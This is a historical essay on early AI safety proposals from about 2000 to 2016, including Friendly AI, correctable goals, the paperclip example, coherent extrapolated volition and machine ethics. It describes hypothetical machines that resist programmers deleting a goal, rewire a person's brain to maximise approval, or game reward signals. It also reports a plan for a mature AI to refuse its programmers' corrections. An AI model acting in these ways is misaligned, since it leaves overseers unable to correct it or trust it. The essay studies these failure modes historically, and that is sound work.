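In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean machines that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. He wanted this to remain true however far the machines improved beyond human ability. He therefore ruled out any method that relied on the machine being stupid or misinformed, and he assumed, like Vinge, that nobody could restrain it by force. He also rejected Bill Joy's proposal to give up the research, arguing that computers would keep getting faster until a rogue state, then a small group and finally one person in a basement could build such a machine. If people could neither restrain these machines nor prevent them from being built,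 they would have to design the machines' goals well.

The difficulty is that designers make mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine has three goals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain that all three are right. Its programmers decide that G3 was an error and try to delete it. The machine predicts that its future self will work towards all three goals if it stops them, but only two if it lets them go ahead. Stopping them is better by its current goals, so it resists. To do this, it only needs to be able to predict its later behaviour, and it doesn't need pride or a fear of death. The inventor in *With Folded Hands* deliberately protected his machines' directive, but Yudkowsky's example shows that a machine could protect its goals without anyone having planned it.

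Yudkowsky noticed that the problem doesn't arise for intermediate goals. A machine driving to a shop for milk will abandon the trip if it learns that the shop is closed, because it was going there only to get milk. He proposed that a machine treat its highest goals similarly, as guesses that may be wrong. It would regard its description of Friendliness as an approximation of something outside itself. If a programmer said that the description was wrong, the machine would learn something about what it was trying to achieve, and so would have its own reason to accept the correction. He called this "external reference semantics".

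He illustrated it with Bayes's theorem. In his example, a machine is 90% confident that an action X is Friendly and also has beliefs about how its programmers will react. The table shows what these beliefs imply for 100,000 imagined cases.

| What the programmer says | Cases where X is Friendly | Cases where X is not | Machine's belief afterwards that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
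| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One sentence from a programmer is enough to reverse a strong opinion held by the machine. If the programmers are silent, the machine becomes slightly more confident that its action is good, because they are more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one. Yudkowsky called this effect an unintended consequence. It could badly mislead the machine if the programmers were silent because they hadn't noticed what the machine was doing.

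The numbers depend on the assumption that programmers almost never condemn a Friendly action by mistake. The machine believes this because the programmers typed it in, and it trusts what they type because it believes they know about Friendliness. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular and that the circularity couldn't be removed, but he didn't think it was fatal. A child who learns from its parents that parents are worth listening to is in much the same position.

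He also warned against a superficial imitation of his scheme. If a programmer gives each goal a number, calls it a probability, and lets certain signals raise or lower it, the machine may simply pursue the signals. In one of his dialogues, a machine concludes that its real goal is to make its programmer satisfied with it, and offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote. But he explained the difference in words and diagrams, and nobody had a working program in which to test it.

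In the last version of the dialogue, the machine has learned that it sometimes gets its goals wrong. Its programmer has told it to love its parents, and it is fairly sure that it should turn the universe into copies of him. It reasons that waiting ten seconds would do little harm if it is right, but acting at once would be a disaster if it is wrong, so it asks him. Users of Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's agents could order them to hand over a decision, but Yudkowsky wanted the machine to understand for itself why it should ask.

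This only works while the machine thinks its programmers know more about Friendliness than it does, and Yudkowsky meant it to outgrow them. Once mature, it would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from anyone else, because he didn't want a small team to impose its morality on the world. If it had reached a terrible conclusion by then, its programmers would have no special power to correct it. He was relying on the machine to have become a better moral philosopher than they were. Good had a similar idea in 1982, when he wondered whether an ultraintelligent machine could solve the problems of ethics for its designers.

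*Creating Friendly AI* is a proposal of nearly book length that discusses the problem of goals in far more detail than anything by Wiener, Good or Minsky. Yudkowsky was also oddly confident. He expected that even a project racing to build an AI would need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours for Friendliness as for everything else, because "there isn't that much to be done".

### Twenty recommendations

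An appendix headed "Relevant Literature" shows what someone who cared intensely about the subject had available to read in 2001. It recommends five works of background non-fiction, mostly on evolution and the mind, ten works of fiction, three films and two web essays. One of the background books is Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas*, which Yudkowsky included for its articles on cooperation. Only the two web essays are specifically about Friendly AI: J. Storrs Hall's "Ethics for Machines" and Peter Voss's criticism of it.

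The appendix doesn't list Wiener's article, any of Good's papers or Minsky's afterword. It also omits Clarke's analysis of Asimov's laws, Fox's work on medical programs, and the technical papers by Weld and Etzioni and by Gordon. It includes a novel by Vinge but not his 1993 essay.

The appendix lists what Yudkowsky thought worth recommending, not everything he could find, so it does not show that he had never heard of these authors. In 1998 he had debated Vinge's essay, which quotes Good's best-known passage. But Weld and Etzioni's paper on safe planners was easy to find, since the standard AI textbook had mentioned it in 1995. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on his topic to cite.

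He was close to right if "major work" means only a sustained account of how to design the goals of a machine smarter than its makers, but wrong if it includes work on making machines do what people want. Like a historian who searches for "AI safety" and finds nothing before 2010, he did not look for his problem under the names that planning researchers and safety engineers had given it. As a result, the first person to work full-time on benevolent design started almost from scratch, when he could have built on at least some earlier methods.

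### Smiles, paperclips and what people would want

A few months before *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a short article, "Super-intelligent machines", in a computer graphics magazine. He proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into much more intelligent machines as their source of reward, so that they would learn to do whatever made people happy. Hibbard described this as giving machines an innate love for all humans.

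One advantage of Hibbard's proposal is that it uses methods AI researchers already had, pattern recognition and reinforcement learning. The obvious objection is that the machine would be rewarded for signs of happiness rather than happiness itself. Yudkowsky later argued that a powerful machine built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. His own dialogue about the rewired brain describes a similar failure, and EURISKO and the circling bicycle were earlier, small-scale examples of programs taking such short cuts. But the recogniser could be made harder to fool, and a person might reasonably prefer Hibbard's imperfect method to one that nobody knew how to program.

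Bostrom's paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003) is now famous for its example of a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips, and which therefore turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The harm requires no hatred of people, and the goal is too trivial to be mistaken for an ambition to rule. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner through the same kind of overproduction, but Bostrom's machine is worse because bankruptcy could not shut it down.

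Bostrom recommended making friendliness the machine's highest goal. He argued that a machine that started out friendly could be relied on to stay friendly, because someone who wants to become a person who would hurt you isn't your friend. This is the same reasoning as in the case of the three goals, and it implies that a machine whose idea of friendliness is slightly wrong would keep that idea too. Yudkowsky had designed his system of correctable goals for that situation. Bostrom cited him, so by 2003 one writer on controlling very capable machines was building on another's recent work, which nobody had done with Good's remarks about docility.

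The 2001 proposal left open what the machine's guesses about Friendliness were meant to approximate. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky answered that the machine should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so a helpful machine should give him box B. Yudkowsky extended this reasoning to all of humanity, and wanted the machine to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

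Yudkowsky's proposal was a serious attempt to answer Minsky's 1984 objection that people don't have a clear set of wishes to express. It also closely resembled the temptation Minsky had warned about, of using a first wish to ask the genie what one really wants. A machine would need a detailed understanding of every person alive to carry out the calculation, and Yudkowsky had no algorithm for it. He offered the idea as a statement of the aim and regarded the theory as unfinished.

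### Machine ethics

Academic philosophers took up a similar question. In "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked how engineers could give machines the ability to make moral decisions, since machines were starting to act with less supervision. They considered programming in an existing theory, such as utilitarianism, and letting a machine acquire good behaviour through learning or simulated evolution, but saw problems with both. For example, calculating all the consequences of an action could take forever, and a machine that learned from people might pick up their faults.

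They also considered how to tell whether the result was good enough. In one test, a judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did in similar situations, without knowing which is which, and picks the less moral of the two. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the person. They recognised that the test might be too easy, because people may expect a machine to behave better than the average person.

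The science writer Mitchell Waldrop had used the name "machine ethics" in a 1987 magazine article, "A Question of Responsibility". Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen helped to make it familiar with "Towards Machine Ethics", which they presented at a 2004 workshop of the main American AI society, the AAAI. The workshop itself was about organisations of software agents. Their program Jeremy, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, scored each possible action by adding up its effects on everyone concerned:

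total = sum of (intensity of pleasure × duration × probability)

The program counted displeasure as negative. In an example with invented numbers, a nurse is deciding whether to remind a patient again about his medicine. The reminder will probably annoy him slightly (−1 × 0.8) and may spare his daughter a great deal of worry (2 × 0.5). If both effects last equally long, reminding him scores 0.2, which is better than the zero for doing nothing. A companion program weighed several duties against each other, because adding up pleasure can lead to treating one person very unfairly.

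Unlike Friendly AI, these programs worked. But users had to enter the estimates themselves, so humans still did the hard part of the judgement, and because the programs only gave advice, they could do little damage by themselves. In November 2005 the AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics near Washington, with contributions from philosophers and computer scientists. From then on the subject had a regular group of authors and a society willing to publish their papers.

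The two groups hardly cited each other. Yudkowsky's appendix omits Allen, Varner and Zinser, whose paper had appeared the year before, and for years machine ethicists made little reference to his work. Hall's "Ethics for Machines" is an exception, since Yudkowsky recommended it and later accounts include it among the early works of machine ethics. The separation came partly from a difference of subject. The philosophers had in mind fairly limited machines in hospitals and offices, and asked which moral theory to give them. Yudkowsky was thinking about machines that could redesign themselves, and didn't want any programmer's theory to be final. But the separation left gaps in both groups' work. The philosophers had referees and working programs, but seldom asked what would happen if a machine became able to rewrite its principles. Yudkowsky asked that constantly, but he published on a website,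 without referees who could make him define his terms.

### Does 2005 mark anything?

The claim that no one worked on the benevolence of very capable machines stopped being true between 2000 and 2003. Through 1999, nobody had the job of keeping such machines harmless. By 2001, there was a full-time researcher, an institute and a book-length proposal, and by the end of 2003 somebody else had cited and extended that work. Fox's project on safe medical programs was older, but he did not study very capable machines.

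Whether the Institute's work amounts to a programme, the fourth grade of attention, depends on how small a programme can be. It had people, money and repeated publication, but all on a small scale. *SIAI*, a later examination of the Institute's finances, lists short-form American charity tax returns for 2002, 2003 and 2004, when only charities with receipts under $100,000 could use that form. The Institute paid its grants to Yudkowsky. According to Timelines, it appointed an executive director in 2004 and raised its first large sum in a campaign that ended in February 2006, when the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations.

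By comparison, DARPA began funding CALO in 2003, a project to build a software assistant for office workers. It reportedly cost about $150 million over five years and involved some 300 researchers. CALO therefore spent roughly 300 times as much each year as the only institute for Friendly AI could have taken in. The Institute published nearly all its work on its own website, so an AI researcher who read only journals and conference proceedings in 2005 would have found the machine ethicists' work but very little by Yudkowsky.

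A defender of the weak claim can fairly argue that one man's work on a website isn't a research field. That is a good reason to set a later boundary, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody was working on the problem.

### When the field took it up

AI researchers took up safety themselves gradually, over about seven years. In 2009 AAAI president Eric Horvitz convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. It reported that its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook came out that December and, according to Timelines, was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky.

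In January 2015 thousands of people, including many leading AI researchers, began signing an open letter that called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," it stated, and an attached document listed problems to work on. Part of a $10 million donation from Elon Musk paid for 37 research projects that year. The signatories named the control of machines as a research topic, which the Dartmouth proposers had not done in 1955.

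"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in 2016, by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities. They chose five problems that machine learning researchers could start on at once:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing programs from collecting reward without doing the job;
- supervising a program when checking its work is expensive;
- exploring safely while learning;
- coping with situations unlike those in training.

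In the early 1980s, Lenat patched a program that exploited its own scoring system. Weld and Etzioni proposed a method for avoiding harmful side effects in 1994, and Perkins and Barto published on safe learning in 2002. By 2016, researchers at leading laboratories had come to treat these problems as parts of a single subject, and counts of safety papers rise from about the same time.
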